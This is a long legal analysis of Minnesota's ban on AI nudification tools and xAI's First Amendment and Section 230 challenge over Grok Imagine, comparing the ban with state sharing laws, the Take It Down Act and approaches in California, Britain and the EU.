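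Supporters of strict liability have a stronger case if they drop the ostrich comparison and argue that the provider is best placed to prevent the harm. The girl in the photograph can't prevent it, and police can act only afterward, if they find the user. The provider decides what to teach the model, which requests to refuse and how quickly to fix gaps, and it knows far more about these things than any judge. Under a negligence test, a court would have to decide whether a filter was reasonable, even though filters change every few months. Strict liability avoids that question by making the provider pay for failures and letting it find the cheapest way to reduce them. When a failure was unavoidable, the cost falls on the business that earns money from the tool, which seems fairer than leaving it with the girl.

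The same reasoning supports strict liability for dynamite, where it works well because a builder who uses less dynamite bears most of the loss from doing without it. But when an image generator refuses a lawful request, the loss falls on the person who wanted the picture. Refusing a doubtful request costs the provider a few cents at most, while granting it might cost $500,000. A provider could therefore rationally refuse hundreds of lawful pictures to avoid one unlawful one.

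The state points out that xAI says it can turn features off selectively. It also quotes a stock market filing in which SpaceX warned investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its AI. Both statements can be true, because xAI controls what Grok can do but not what people ask of it or how ingeniously they ask. Leaving the nudification feature on is within a company's control, but Minnesota's ban also covers a company that turned the feature off if a user finds a way to turn it back on.

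The state's comparisons come mostly from areas of law where liability depends on fault. Its brief relies on *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court considered free software that millions of people used to copy music illegally. The Court said that pursuing the distributor may be the only practical remedy when there are too many infringers to sue. But it held that Grokster could be held liable because there was evidence that the company had promoted its software for copying music, not merely because it had distributed a tool that people abused. Vicarious liability, another theory the Court described, is closer to what Minnesota wants, since it can apply to a company that did not know about the infringement. Even so, that theory is aimed at a business that profits from wrongdoing and declines to use its power to stop it, rather than a provider that tries to stop it and fails.

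The brief also cites decisions upholding restrictions on advertising drug paraphernalia, and it describes one as concerning objects "designed or intended for use" with drugs. The phrase "designed or intended" fits an app that promises to undress any girl but not a general image generator with a filter.

Product liability is a more promising comparison because strict liability is normal there. The state cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against a chatbot company after her son's suicide. If a chatbot is a product, an image generator may be one as well. But the injured person still has to show that the product was defective, and in design cases courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. A provider with the best filter available could win under that rule but would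 lose under the ban.

### What changed in Grok

Minnesota's ban was in force from August 1 to October 2, which gives some evidence of how a provider responds. xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users in the state because of the possible fines, according to MPR News (2026). In July, Kosseff had summarized xAI's position as "no business case to offer the technology, at least in Minnesota."

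The outcome was less drastic. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and added Minnesota-specific restrictions to Grok Imagine. xAI also said that moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesotans had increased by more than 10 percent. The company's rules already prohibited users everywhere from nudifying real people or putting them in sexual settings, so the ban made xAI enforce its stated policy more strictly.

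Both sides can use xAI's extra moderation in Minnesota as evidence. The state can argue that the ban worked within weeks and that xAI could have done more all along. It can also ask why the company left nudification on in Wisconsin if it could turn it off in Minnesota. xAI can argue that the extra moderation is the chilling effect it predicted, and that this effect has now been quantified.

The number is hard to interpret, though. If Grok had been stopping 50 of every 1,000 editing requests, a 10 percent increase would bring that to 55. If xAI meant ten percentage points, it would be 150. More importantly, the figure does not distinguish requests to undress a classmate from requests to see oneself in a swimsuit. If nearly all the additional refusals were of requests like the first, the ban did what its sponsors intended while blocking almost no lawful speech. If most were of requests like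 the second, it suppressed a good deal of harmless expression. xAI could sort a sample of the refused requests and give the court the results, and it would have a strong motive to do so if they favored it.

The changes also hurt xAI's request for an injunction. The company had already adapted its product by the time Judge Frank ruled on September 4, and he found it had not shown that penalties or a loss of customers were likely to happen soon. A provider challenging the law therefore has to either disobey it and risk the penalty, or obey it and risk a court deciding that the danger of a penalty has passed. The usual response is that losing the ability to speak can itself be an irreparable harm, but then the company has to prove that the law restricts its own speech or that of somebody it can represent.

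The appeals court's October 2 order removed the immediate legal reason for the Minnesota restrictions. There seems to be no public account of whether xAI has lifted them or what other providers changed in August. Ticong expects that if more states pass similar laws, other image generators will face the same choice and one product will behave differently from state to state.

xAI may have good reason to leave the restrictions in place. If Minnesota eventually wins, it might seek penalties for pictures that users made while the injunction was in effect. The Supreme Court left a question of this kind open in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), where Justice John Paul Stevens argued that a temporary injunction does not give permanent immunity and Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that it should. A company facing up to $500,000 per picture might not want to find out which of them was right.

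### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It prohibits treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied, and it overrides conflicting state laws. If Section 230 covers Grok's pictures, Minnesota cannot make xAI pay for them, even if the First Amendment would allow it.

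The statute protects a company only for information that comes from somebody else, which is a difficulty for xAI. A company loses the protection if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If a man uploads a finished fake to X, the platform has had no part in making it. But if he uploads a photograph of a clothed woman and Grok returns one of her naked, he has supplied the photograph and the idea while Grok has generated the body, so it is hard to say that xAI had no part in making the picture.

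The social media platform X sued Minnesota in April 2025 over the state's law on election deepfakes. In MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein explained the Section 230 claim as an objection to making a platform liable for content that its users created. That is a conventional use of Section 230, but it would be a considerable step to extend it from a site that displays pictures to a program that makes them.

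Both xAI and the state have trouble arguing about who creates Grok's images, because the answer that helps each of them on free speech hurts it on Section 230. In its complaint, xAI calls Grok's output "images and videos that users create," which supports a claim to Section 230 protection. But the more the pictures belong to users, the weaker xAI's claim that the ban restricts its own speech. The state insists that Grok only helps users to make content, so that xAI has no free speech rights at stake. That comes close to conceding that the content comes from somebody else, which would help xAI under Section 230. To support its argument, the state quotes a passage about tools that help other people communicate from *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019). In that case, a mother sued a website after her son died of drugs he had arranged to buy through it, and she lost because Section 230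 protected the website.

The state can also try to get around Section 230 by arguing that it is regulating how a product works. That argument survived a motion to dismiss in the state's lawsuit accusing TikTok of designing its app in ways that harm young people. In March, Judge Rachna Sullivan of the Hennepin County District Court ruled that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the state's claims (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026). She reasoned that the state was objecting to how the app's features "are designed to facilitate known harm" and not to particular content.

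The comparison has some force because a nudification tool is also a feature, but the decision comes from a state trial court, which federal judges need not follow. The ban also ties liability more closely to content than the TikTok lawsuit does, because each violation depends on what a particular picture shows. And the judge referred to "known harm," while the ban does not require Ellison's lawyers to prove that xAI knew what people were doing with Grok, though they could probably prove that it knew by January.

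Neither of the state's two briefs against an injunction discusses Section 230, since both are about the First Amendment. Section 230 could matter to other companies even if it does not help xAI. For instance, the ban forbids advertising nudification services, and a social network that carried such an advertisement could argue that someone else wrote it.

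## Would a narrower law protect children as well?

xAI argues that Minnesota could have relied on laws it already had, including the state's law against sharing sexual deepfakes and the federal Take It Down Act. The state law has a criminal and a civil version, both passed in 2023. Under section 617.262, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts*, it is a crime to share a realistic fake on purpose if you know, or reasonably should know, that the person shown did not agree. Section 604.32, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Cause of Action for Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake* (2025), lets that person sue, but only somebody who actually knew.

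The Take It Down Act also has two parts. Its criminal ban took effect when President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a process for removing images at the request of the person shown, according to the Congressional Research Service.

| | Nudification ban | State criminal law | State civil law | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Providers and advertisers | Whoever shares the image | Whoever shares the image | Whoever publishes it online, and platforms that don't remove it on request |
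| Body parts | Primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, breast | Genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed nipple | Same as the criminal law | Uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or female nipple |
| Does consent matter? | No | Yes, consent to sharing | Yes, consent to public sharing | Yes, for adults |
| Knowledge or intent | None required | Intentional sharing, with at least reason to know that consent was missing | Knowledge that consent was missing | Knowing publication; for adults, also harm or intent to harm; for minors, also intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify sexual desire |
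| Must someone share it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main exceptions | Tools that need substantial skill | Public interest, science, education, medicine, police, courts | Similar, but public-interest and scientific fakes need a clear label | Public concern (for adults), medicine, education, police, courts |
| Remedy | Up to $500,000 per violation; damages | Usually a gross misdemeanor; up to three years in prison in worse cases, such as posting on a website | Damages, the sharer's profits, up to $100,000 more, legal fees, a court order | Up to two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child; removal within 48 hours |

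The sharing laws would not cover most of xAI's examples, because they require a lack of consent and exempt matters of public interest. But they are not narrower in every respect. Minnesota's two versions cover the nipple "of an individual," man or woman, so a user who shared a realistic fake of a shirtless President Trump would have to rely on the public-interest exception.

Children have more protection than the table shows, because child pornography laws also apply. Under federal law, which Congress strengthened in the PROTECT Act of 2003, an altered picture that appears to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct is child pornography. Possessing such a picture is a crime even if nobody else sees it, and Minnesota has a similar law.

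RAINN's *Support HF 1606*, a handout for legislators, says that Minnesota punishes sharing deepfakes but "does not prohibit the creation of such images." That is true for adults but only partly true for children. The child pornography laws already cover images of children that show sexual conduct, including a lewd display of the genitals, but they don't cover every nude picture, and they certainly don't cover a picture altered to show a girl in a bikini.

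### Where the sharing laws fall short

If Kelley is right that her friend kept his pictures on his own computer, none of the sharing laws applied to what he did. The ban would not have punished him either, but it might have stopped him from getting the pictures.

Blackmail is a less obvious gap. The state's criminal law covers only sharing a fake with someone other than the person it depicts, so a man who sends a girl a fake of herself, and only to her, has not yet broken that law. But the Take It Down Act punishes threats to publish such images, and extortion is a crime anyway, so the difficulty in these cases is catching the blackmailer.

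The state may have undercut its own claim that the sharing laws do not cover the tool. In its brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that Grok Imagine disseminates a nudified image by delivering it to the user who asked for it. If that is right, the criminal law might already apply to a provider that delivered the image intentionally and had reason to know the person depicted had not consented. A court might well reject that reading, and the law gives immunity to online services that carry other people's content. But if the state's definition is correct, Minnesota already has something like a ban on the tool that applies only when the provider is at fault.

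When the maker is anonymous, a victim has nobody to sue. The civil law helps a little by starting the deadline for suing only when she discovers that someone has shared the fake, and by requiring the court to let her file confidentially. The federal removal rule is much more useful because a platform must act on her request no matter who posted the picture.

A victim must still find the picture before she can report it. Mallory Jones, whose account RAINN gave to legislators, did not know for more than seven months that a man had put deepfakes of her on several pornography sites under her real name. The deepfakes drew hundreds of thousands of views each. A 48-hour removal deadline would not have helped her until she knew what to report.

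The removal rule is also little help at school. When boys show each other a fake on a phone at lunch, there may be no platform to notify. The sharing laws do apply to the boys, usually through juvenile court, and the girl's family could sue, but a 15-year-old probably couldn't pay $100,000. Parents may reasonably prefer to stop the app from making the picture rather than prosecute a classmate afterward. For harm between children, this is the best argument for regulating providers, whether or not the picture would count as child pornography.

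Foreign apps are a problem for the ban too. Ellison's office objects that criminal laws work only if the user is within reach of Minnesota's courts, but the ban has the same limit with app owners. A company with no American staff or assets can ignore a $500,000 penalty about as easily as a foreign user can ignore a criminal charge. The ban's rule against advertising may help if the advertiser is in the United States. Representative Hanson told a House committee that nudification apps were available "in nearly every app store," but the ban penalizes whoever owns or controls the app, which usually won't be the store.

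### Have these laws failed?

Ellison's lawyers say existing laws "have not staunched the tide" of abuse on Grok. Their evidence is mostly xAI's own 2026 record of suspended accounts, arrests and more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC.

That record doesn't test the removal rule very well. xAI gave the figures in July, about two months after platforms had to start complying, so most of the period they cover came before the rule, as did the flood of Grok images in January. The reports also concern suspected child sexual abuse material, which was illegal long before deepfake laws existed. Such abuse has continued despite the laws against child pornography, so continued abuse alone doesn't prove that a law is inadequate.

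A better test would measure how many removal requests platforms receive, how often they meet the deadline and how often the pictures return. For the state's own laws, it would also count how many people prosecutors have charged since 2023 and how many victims have won money. The state's brief does not provide these figures. xAI points out that the laws exist, but that does not prove they work.

The lack of evidence could hurt Minnesota if the courts apply strict scrutiny. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a law that required cable operators to fully scramble sexual channels or show them only late at night. Households could already ask their cable company to block the channels, but few had done so. The Court held that the government had to prove this milder remedy would be ineffective, and that low use was not enough proof.

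Ellison's lawyers also rely on *Playboy*, because the Court called targeted blocking less restrictive than banning. They say the nudification ban is a targeted block, since xAI can switch off one feature. But the blocking in *Playboy* happened when a customer asked for it, which is closer to a removal request than to a ban. The state's best answer is that a girl may not know to ask for removal because she may not know that her picture exists, whereas a household knows which channels it receives.

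### The Justice Department's statement

The US Justice Department filed a statement of interest on August 18, which lets the federal government give a court its views without becoming a party. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, the department objected only to how the legislature drafted the ban, not to Minnesota's aim.

The department named the PROTECT Act and the Take It Down Act as examples of narrower laws. It argued that federal law applies only to people who act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and covers images of adults only if those adults have not consented. Minnesota's ban has none of these limits. The department gave the example of a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which federal law would not cover but the ban might.

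The comparison accurately shows that Congress wrote a narrower law, but not that the narrower law protects people as well. The Take It Down Act does nothing for an adult whose picture stays on somebody's computer. States often pass stricter laws than Congress does, and these are unlawful only if federal law overrides them or the Constitution forbids them.

The rest of the statement was about industrial policy. The department cited executive orders calling for a single national standard on AI in place of "50 discordant state ones." An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so the judge learns what the administration wants, but xAI gains little legal argument. The department also wrote that states should avoid "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security," as quoted in Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification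 Ban*. A filter on nude pictures seems unlikely to do that, although a different filter for every state would be a real nuisance.

Both headlines slightly overstate the filing, because the department did not ask the judge to grant an injunction. Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026), a notice for lawyers, describes the statement more neutrally, as comparing and contrasting state and federal law. Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, calls it "effectively supporting" xAI, which seems about right, since xAI was complaining about every difference the department stressed.

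Klasfeld also suspects the statement was a favor to Musk, whom he describes as Trump's biggest donor. He notes that Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, submitted it and had represented one of Trump's co-defendants. Klasfeld offers no direct evidence of a favor, though his suspicion is understandable. The two laws do differ, whatever the motive for listing the differences.

### Why the ban ignores consent

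At a hearing on August 19, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, said that Minnesota could fix the ban by focusing on consent and distribution. He complained that the state would punish xAI "for allowing a user to nudify themselves."

One of the bill's sponsors has said that covering consensual images was "intentional," because a tool cannot determine whether the person shown agreed. An image generator receives a photograph and a request, and the photograph looks the same whether the woman in it is the user, the user's wife or a stranger. An app can ask whether the user has consent, but the user can lie, and RAINN told legislators that in one study fewer than half of nudification apps asked.

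This is a convincing reason not to let providers rely on the user's word, but it doesn't explain why the law should forbid an image when the provider can *prove* consent. Suppose the ban had an exception for images where the provider could prove that the person shown had in fact agreed. A company that couldn't tell whether the person had agreed would take the same risk as now, so it would have the same reason to refuse. A company that supplies software to surgeons and has signed consent forms from their patients would be safe from liability.

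Consent is harder to prove for a service open to everybody. A provider could require a live camera check that the user's face matches the face in the photograph, but someone could force a girlfriend to sit in front of the camera. The company would also then hold a collection of nude pictures linked to verified faces, which hackers would want to steal. The exception would also have to exclude minors, who cannot validly agree to sexual images of themselves. With those limits, it would preserve medical uses and some adult selfies, but it would also allow a small number of coerced images. Most general services would probably not bother with the checks, so ordinary users might gain little.

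A weaker law that exempted a provider from liability if the user ticked a box would protect much more speech. It would also make the ban ineffective, because a boy who wanted a fake nude of his classmate would tick the box.

### Other ways to narrow the ban

The easiest change would be to shorten the list of body parts. Minnesota could return to the list in its sharing laws, which the bill's first draft used. That would allow a shopper to see herself in a swimsuit, but it would still cover most pictures of shirtless men because the list includes any exposed nipple. The picture of Governors Pritzker and Christie as sumo wrestlers would remain in doubt for the same reason. The federal list covers only female nipples and leaves out the buttocks and inner thigh, so it would allow both that picture and the one of Trump in the pool.

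A narrower law would not protect people whom users put in underwear or swimwear against their will, as users did to many women and girls with Grok in January. Allowing swimsuit previews does not seem worth taking that protection away from a 12-year-old. A legislature could keep the present list for children and use the federal one for adults. Women would still have no remedy against bikini edits under this law, but the change would remove the examples that critics find easiest to ridicule.

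A ban limited to minors would narrow the law further. It would no longer cover images of politicians or adults' selfies, and consent would no longer matter. It would also leave Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley, who asked for the law, unprotected. Adults appeared in most of the sexualized images that researchers counted in January. Providers would also have to judge ages from photographs, and software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Even if careful companies refused pictures of anyone who looked young, a careless one would undress an underage girl who looked 20. Children would probably be somewhat less safe than under a rule that protects everyone, because a provider that switched the function off for all pictures would lose sales of legal images of adults.

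Dunn also proposed a safe harbor for platforms that act in good faith. The ban's nearest equivalent is a clause that, according to the Minnesota House Research Department, leaves Section 230 unchanged. That clause may not help a company whose own program made the picture.

How much protection victims would lose under a safe harbor depends on what a provider must do to qualify. Requiring only a written policy would do almost nothing for victims, since xAI's terms already forbid nudification. Assistant Attorney General Janine Kimble made this point at the hearing, noting that xAI was still reporting tens of thousands of users. A stricter version could require a provider to test its filter before release, keep records, fix failures within days and publish the results. A company that met those conditions could grant doubtful requests with less fear of liability, and it would have a reason to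 look for abuse rather than avoid finding it.

Even a good filter would miss some nudified pictures of girls. The law could exempt careful providers from the state's penalty but still let victims sue them for damages. A provider would then pay for the injury without also facing a possible $500,000 penalty for each picture. This seems fair, though the damages might still alarm a company with millions of users.

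A safe harbor would not make the banned pictures lawful. Providers would still refuse an adult who wants a nude edit of her own photograph, because a provider that deliberately allowed such edits could hardly claim to be trying to prevent them.

An express exception for parody should not weaken the ban if, as Ellison's lawyers insist, the ban already exempts parody. Writing the exception into the law would bind private plaintiffs and later attorneys general too. But a program makes the picture before anyone knows what it is for. A man could call a nude fake of his boss satire, and the users who allegedly made Grok show a British member of Parliament drugged and ready for assault could claim the exception because she is a politician.

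The civil sharing law has a partial solution. Its public-interest exception applies only if the person sharing the image clearly identifies it as fake and tries in good faith to stop it from spreading further. An image generator could add the label, but the good-faith condition makes little sense for a joke, which people share because they want others to see it. Using the federal list of body parts would take the pool, the wrestlers and the shirtless strongman out of the ban without anybody having to decide what counts as satire. A parody exception would then matter mainly for realistic nudity, such as *South Park*'s naked president, where the risk of abuse is greatest.

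Minnesota could also punish the people who make the images. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5310* (2026) would have made it a felony to create or share a nudified image if the person knew, or reasonably should have known, that its subject did not consent. It had exceptions for medicine, science and labeled images of public interest. The bill would have closed the gap in Kelley's case without restricting any software, but it was posted on May 18, the last day of the regular session, too late to pass.

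The bill is harsher than the ban in that it could send individuals to prison. It keeps the list of body parts that includes the inner thigh, so a man who made a realistic image of a colleague in a swimsuit without her agreement could face five years in prison, or ten if he meant to harass her. The penalties could also apply to teenagers. Klasfeld lists the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota among the groups concerned about the ban's reach, but Mohamed's letter on its behalf supported the ban, partly because it did not criminalize individuals. A law against making the images would lose some of the ban's supporters, though it would satisfy some of xAI's objections.

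Such a law would also leave the state looking for anonymous users one at a time. It would protect children best if combined with some duty on providers, which would reopen the dispute over what that duty should be.

### Bans on tools elsewhere

California's Assembly Bill 621, signed in October 2025, extended the state's civil law on sexual deepfakes to people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the abuse. A company that supplies services a deepfake pornography site needs to run is presumed to know what the site does if it continues for more than 30 days after receiving evidence. This addresses the worry that a knowledge test rewards companies for not looking, because anyone can send them the evidence. It does less for the first victims, whose pictures are made before anyone has sent it.

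Britain has targeted both users and tools. Since early 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, unless the accused reasonably believed the adult had consented. In December 2025 the government also promised to outlaw nudification tools. Its proposals focused on tools designed for that purpose, which spares ordinary image editors. This approach also avoids testing each user's consent, because an app designed to undress strangers has few lawful uses.

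The European Union was also moving toward a ban in August, according to The Next Web. The version the European Parliament supported in March 2026 covers AI systems that make sexually explicit or intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. It exempts systems with effective safety measures against such pictures. The Parliament's version therefore includes the two main changes that Dunn later asked Minnesota to make: a consent condition and protection for providers with safeguards.

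Grok Imagine shows how much these choices matter. A ban on tools designed for nudification would probably not cover it, although the lawsuits over "Spicy Mode" may produce evidence about what xAI designed it to do. Under California's approach, the outcome would depend on what the company knew and whether it had facilitated the abuse. Under the European Parliament's version, a regulator would have to decide whether Grok's filters were effective, which they plainly were not in the first days of January. After xAI tightened them that month, Grok still posted some pictures of people in minimal attire, and the regulator would have to determine how many of those people had consented.

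## What the courts have decided and left open

No court has decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment. Judge Frank twice refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had sued so late, but the Eighth Circuit suspended it on October 2 without giving reasons.

The order of the constitutional questions favors the state, which needs to win on only one of them. xAI has to show that it can assert someone's right to speak, that the ban restricts speech and not merely a product, that the state cannot justify the restriction, and that the unlawful effects are large enough to invalidate the whole law.

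### Whose speech the ban restricts

Minnesota Attorney General Ellison's office argues that offering the public a tool is not speech, even if people use it to speak. The office writes in its main brief that xAI has identified nothing expressive about Grok Imagine apart from what users ask it to make.

xAI relies on three Supreme Court decisions about the means of speaking. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) it struck down limits on campaign spending, and in *Murdock v. Pennsylvania* (1943) a license fee for people who sold religious literature door to door. Ellison's lawyers answer that the newspapers, candidates and missionaries in those cases were speaking for themselves, and that xAI is not.

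That is a fair distinction, but a law against selling any printer that can print criticism of the governor would plainly be an attack on speech, even though the printer company isn't speaking. It would be strange if the company could not object.

xAI might claim that the pictures are partly its own speech, because its staff decide what Grok will and will not make. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives this some support. The Supreme Court wrote there that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own rules. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether the same would be true if a company left the decisions to an AI model, since perhaps no human being would then have made an expressive choice. A filter against nudity does look like a human choice. A fake nude that gets past the filter does not, and xAI would hardly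 want to call it the company's message.

It is more natural for xAI to assert its users' rights. Under *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), a party asserting other people's rights must have suffered its own injury, have a close relationship with those people, and show that something hinders them from suing. Ellison's lawyers say that nothing stops Grok's users from suing. Courts are more lenient in overbreadth cases, where they mainly ask whether the party will argue the point vigorously and whether its interests match those of the people it represents. Here the state relies on xAI's own rules, which forbid "nudifying real persons."

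The precedents on businesses asserting their customers' rights favor xAI more than Ellison's lawyers suggest. In *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Munson* (1984), which those lawyers cite, the Supreme Court let a professional fundraiser assert the rights of the charities that hired it. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), booksellers challenged a law against displaying sexual material where children could look through it. The Court let them assert their customers' rights because sellers might censor themselves, which would leave customers with no case to bring.

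The state also cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida chatbot lawsuit, as an example of a court treating AI as a product. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's words are speech. But she allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights, which Ellison's lawyers say xAI can't do.

However, the booksellers wanted to sell the books, while xAI forbids nudification. The state's objection holds only as far as xAI's rules match the ban, so a court may have to decide what the ban covers before it can decide whether xAI is the right party to challenge it.

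### A product feature or a picture

The strongest cases Ellison's lawyers cite are about copyright and guns. One is *Green*, the source of the lock-pick comparison. In another, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a different appeals court found nothing expressive in computer code for 3D-printing guns.

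These decisions show that government can regulate what software does, but they are less helpful for software that makes pictures. The copyright law in *Green* and *Corley* applied equally to a locked cartoon and a locked horror film, so the legality of the unlocking program did not depend on what the film showed. A printed gun is not speech, whereas Grok produces images, and xAI's liability depends on what they show. *Corley* also partly weakens the state's position, because the court accepted that computer code can be speech and therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

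In its September 4 press release, Minnesota Attorney General Ellison's office called the statute a law "banning the publication of AI-nudified images." That is inaccurate, since the ban applies whether or not anyone publishes anything, and a press release doesn't bind the state in court. The wording is still awkward because it describes the law in terms of images, while the office was arguing that the ban has nothing to do with content.

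The Supreme Court's leading decision on content-based laws is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), about a town that set different size and time limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs directing people to events. The Court held that a law that makes such distinctions on its face must pass strict scrutiny, even if the government's motive is innocent. Ellison's lawyers prefer *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Court treated a billboard rule as neutral even though officials had to read a billboard to apply it. They read it only to find out whether it advertised something on the same site. Minnesota's ban depends on which parts of the body a picture shows, which seems much closer to a distinction based on subject matter.

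The Eighth Circuit decided a closer case in *Ness v. City of Bloomington* (2021). Bloomington, a suburb of Minneapolis, banned photographing or filming children in its parks without a parent's consent. The court held that taking a picture is protected as part of the process of speaking, and that the rule was content-based because officials had to examine the picture to see whether it showed a child. The rule failed strict scrutiny as applied to a woman documenting a local controversy. *Ness* helps xAI because it protects making pictures as well as sharing them. But it predates *City of Austin*, so its reasoning about examining the picture may now be less persuasive.

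The state also argues that a law's purpose can make it content-neutral. Courts have let cities restrict strip clubs to reduce crime in the surrounding streets, on the theory that the restrictions target the crime rather than the dancing. Ellison's lawyers say the ban is similarly aimed at "harmful weaponizations of nudity." But crime near a strip club is separate from what the dancers express, whereas the state says nudification injures a woman as soon as the picture exists, even if she never hears of it. If so, the injury comes from what the picture shows. The state relies on this immediate injury to explain why laws on sharing come too late, but that makes it harder to argue that the ban has nothing to do with content.

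In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court called the state's law against sharing private sexual images content-neutral because whether a picture was legal to share depended on whether the person in it had agreed. The law therefore protected privacy and did not single out a subject. Minnesota can't easily use this reasoning because its ban ignores consent. The legislature left consent out to make the ban easier to enforce, but that choice may have exposed the ban to a much stricter constitutional test.

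### Whether the state can justify the restriction

If the courts accept that the ban is content-neutral, Minnesota has a good chance, but it could still lose. Ellison's lawyers cite *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) for an example of a content-neutral law. Massachusetts had made it a crime, with some exceptions, to stand within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance. The Supreme Court agreed that the law was content-neutral but unanimously struck it down, because it burdened more speech than necessary and the state had not shown that it had seriously tried milder measures.

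Minnesota has tried milder measures, its laws on sharing intimate images, but has offered no figures on how well they worked. This gap would weaken the state's case less under intermediate scrutiny than under strict scrutiny, because courts applying intermediate scrutiny allow a state some judgment about which methods will be effective.

Ellison's lawyers say that the ban would also pass strict scrutiny. They cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld, under that standard, a rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. They write that Minnesota's ban is "tightly coextensive with its aim" because it forbids only the technology that causes the injury, not nude pictures or image editing in general.

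That is persuasive for a site that exists to undress strangers. It is much less persuasive for the swimsuit pictures and for adults who edit photographs of themselves, because it is hard to identify any injury there that the state needs to prevent. The ban's lack of a knowledge requirement would also count against it. Partly for this reason, Masnick hoped in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* that the company would rely more on *Casillas*.

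xAI may have missed an argument here. A law can fail strict scrutiny by restricting too little, because a state that tolerates equally harmful speech casts doubt on its reasons for banning the rest. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children partly because the state had left violent cartoons and other media alone. Minnesota's technical-skill exemption invites the same objection, since an expert may make by hand the fake that Grok may not. Yet Ellison's lawyers write that xAI does not argue that the ban restricts too little. If xAI did, they would presumably answer that nobody makes millions of fakes by hand, and they could quote *Williams-Yulee*, in which the Court said that a state need not tackle every part of a problem at once. That would be a respectable answer, though it relies on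 the number of pictures and not on the injury done by each.

### Counting the good and bad applications

Even if xAI persuades a court that the ban is unconstitutional when it stops a shopper from previewing a swimsuit, the ban might survive. xAI wants the court to strike down the whole law, and *Moody* made that harder.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, asked the courts to throw out in full two laws, one in Florida and one in Texas, that limited how social media platforms could moderate what people posted. The parties and the lower courts focused mostly on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back because nobody had worked out whether the laws also applied to such things as private messages, email filters and payment apps, or whether applying them there would be constitutional. The justices said that challenging a whole law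 makes a case harder to win, because a court must first establish everything the law does and then weigh the unconstitutional applications against the rest.

A month after *Moody*, the Eighth Circuit threw out an injunction against an Iowa law that removed books with descriptions of sex acts from school libraries, because the trial judge had not properly done the weighing that *Moody* requires (*GLBT Youth in Iowa Schools Task Force v. Reynolds*, 2024). Ellison's lawyers cite that decision and several later ones in which challengers lost for similar reasons.

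Ellison's lawyers are right that xAI offers thin evidence of harm to lawful speech. They note that the company gives figures for suspended accounts, reports to NCMEC and arrests, but uses only the words "many" and "wide range" for the lawful pictures it says the ban threatens. Some of its examples of Grok's ordinary uses, such as coloring pages and candle advertisements, have nothing to do with the ban.

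The state doesn't have a proper figure for the share of pictures covered by Minnesota's ban that are abusive either, though it doesn't have to supply one. The Next Web reports that at the August 19 hearing the state cited a figure that about 95 percent of deepfake images are nonconsensual and sexually explicit. That figure resembles the older counts of online deepfake videos, which can't be used to calculate that share.

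The ratio that xAI has to prove is itself unsettled. *Moody* first requires the unconstitutional applications to be substantial in relation to the legitimate ones, then shortly afterward requires them to "substantially outweigh" the legitimate ones. If 400 of every thousand pictures that the ban stopped were lawful, xAI might win under the first version but would lose under a literal reading of the second, because 400 does not outweigh 600. Ellison's lawyers quote the second version from a 2026 Eighth Circuit decision, *Iowa Safe Schools v. Reynolds*.

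It is also not obvious what to count. I have been counting pictures, as both sides mostly do, but the ban regulates services, and *Moody* was concerned with how a law applied to different companies and functions. If a court counted services, the ban's legitimate applications would be to dedicated undressing apps and its doubtful ones to general image generators, each of which might serve far more people than any of the apps. A court could also count the pictures that providers refuse to make out of caution, including some that the ban does not cover. xAI would do best under this last method, but has less evidence for it than for the others.

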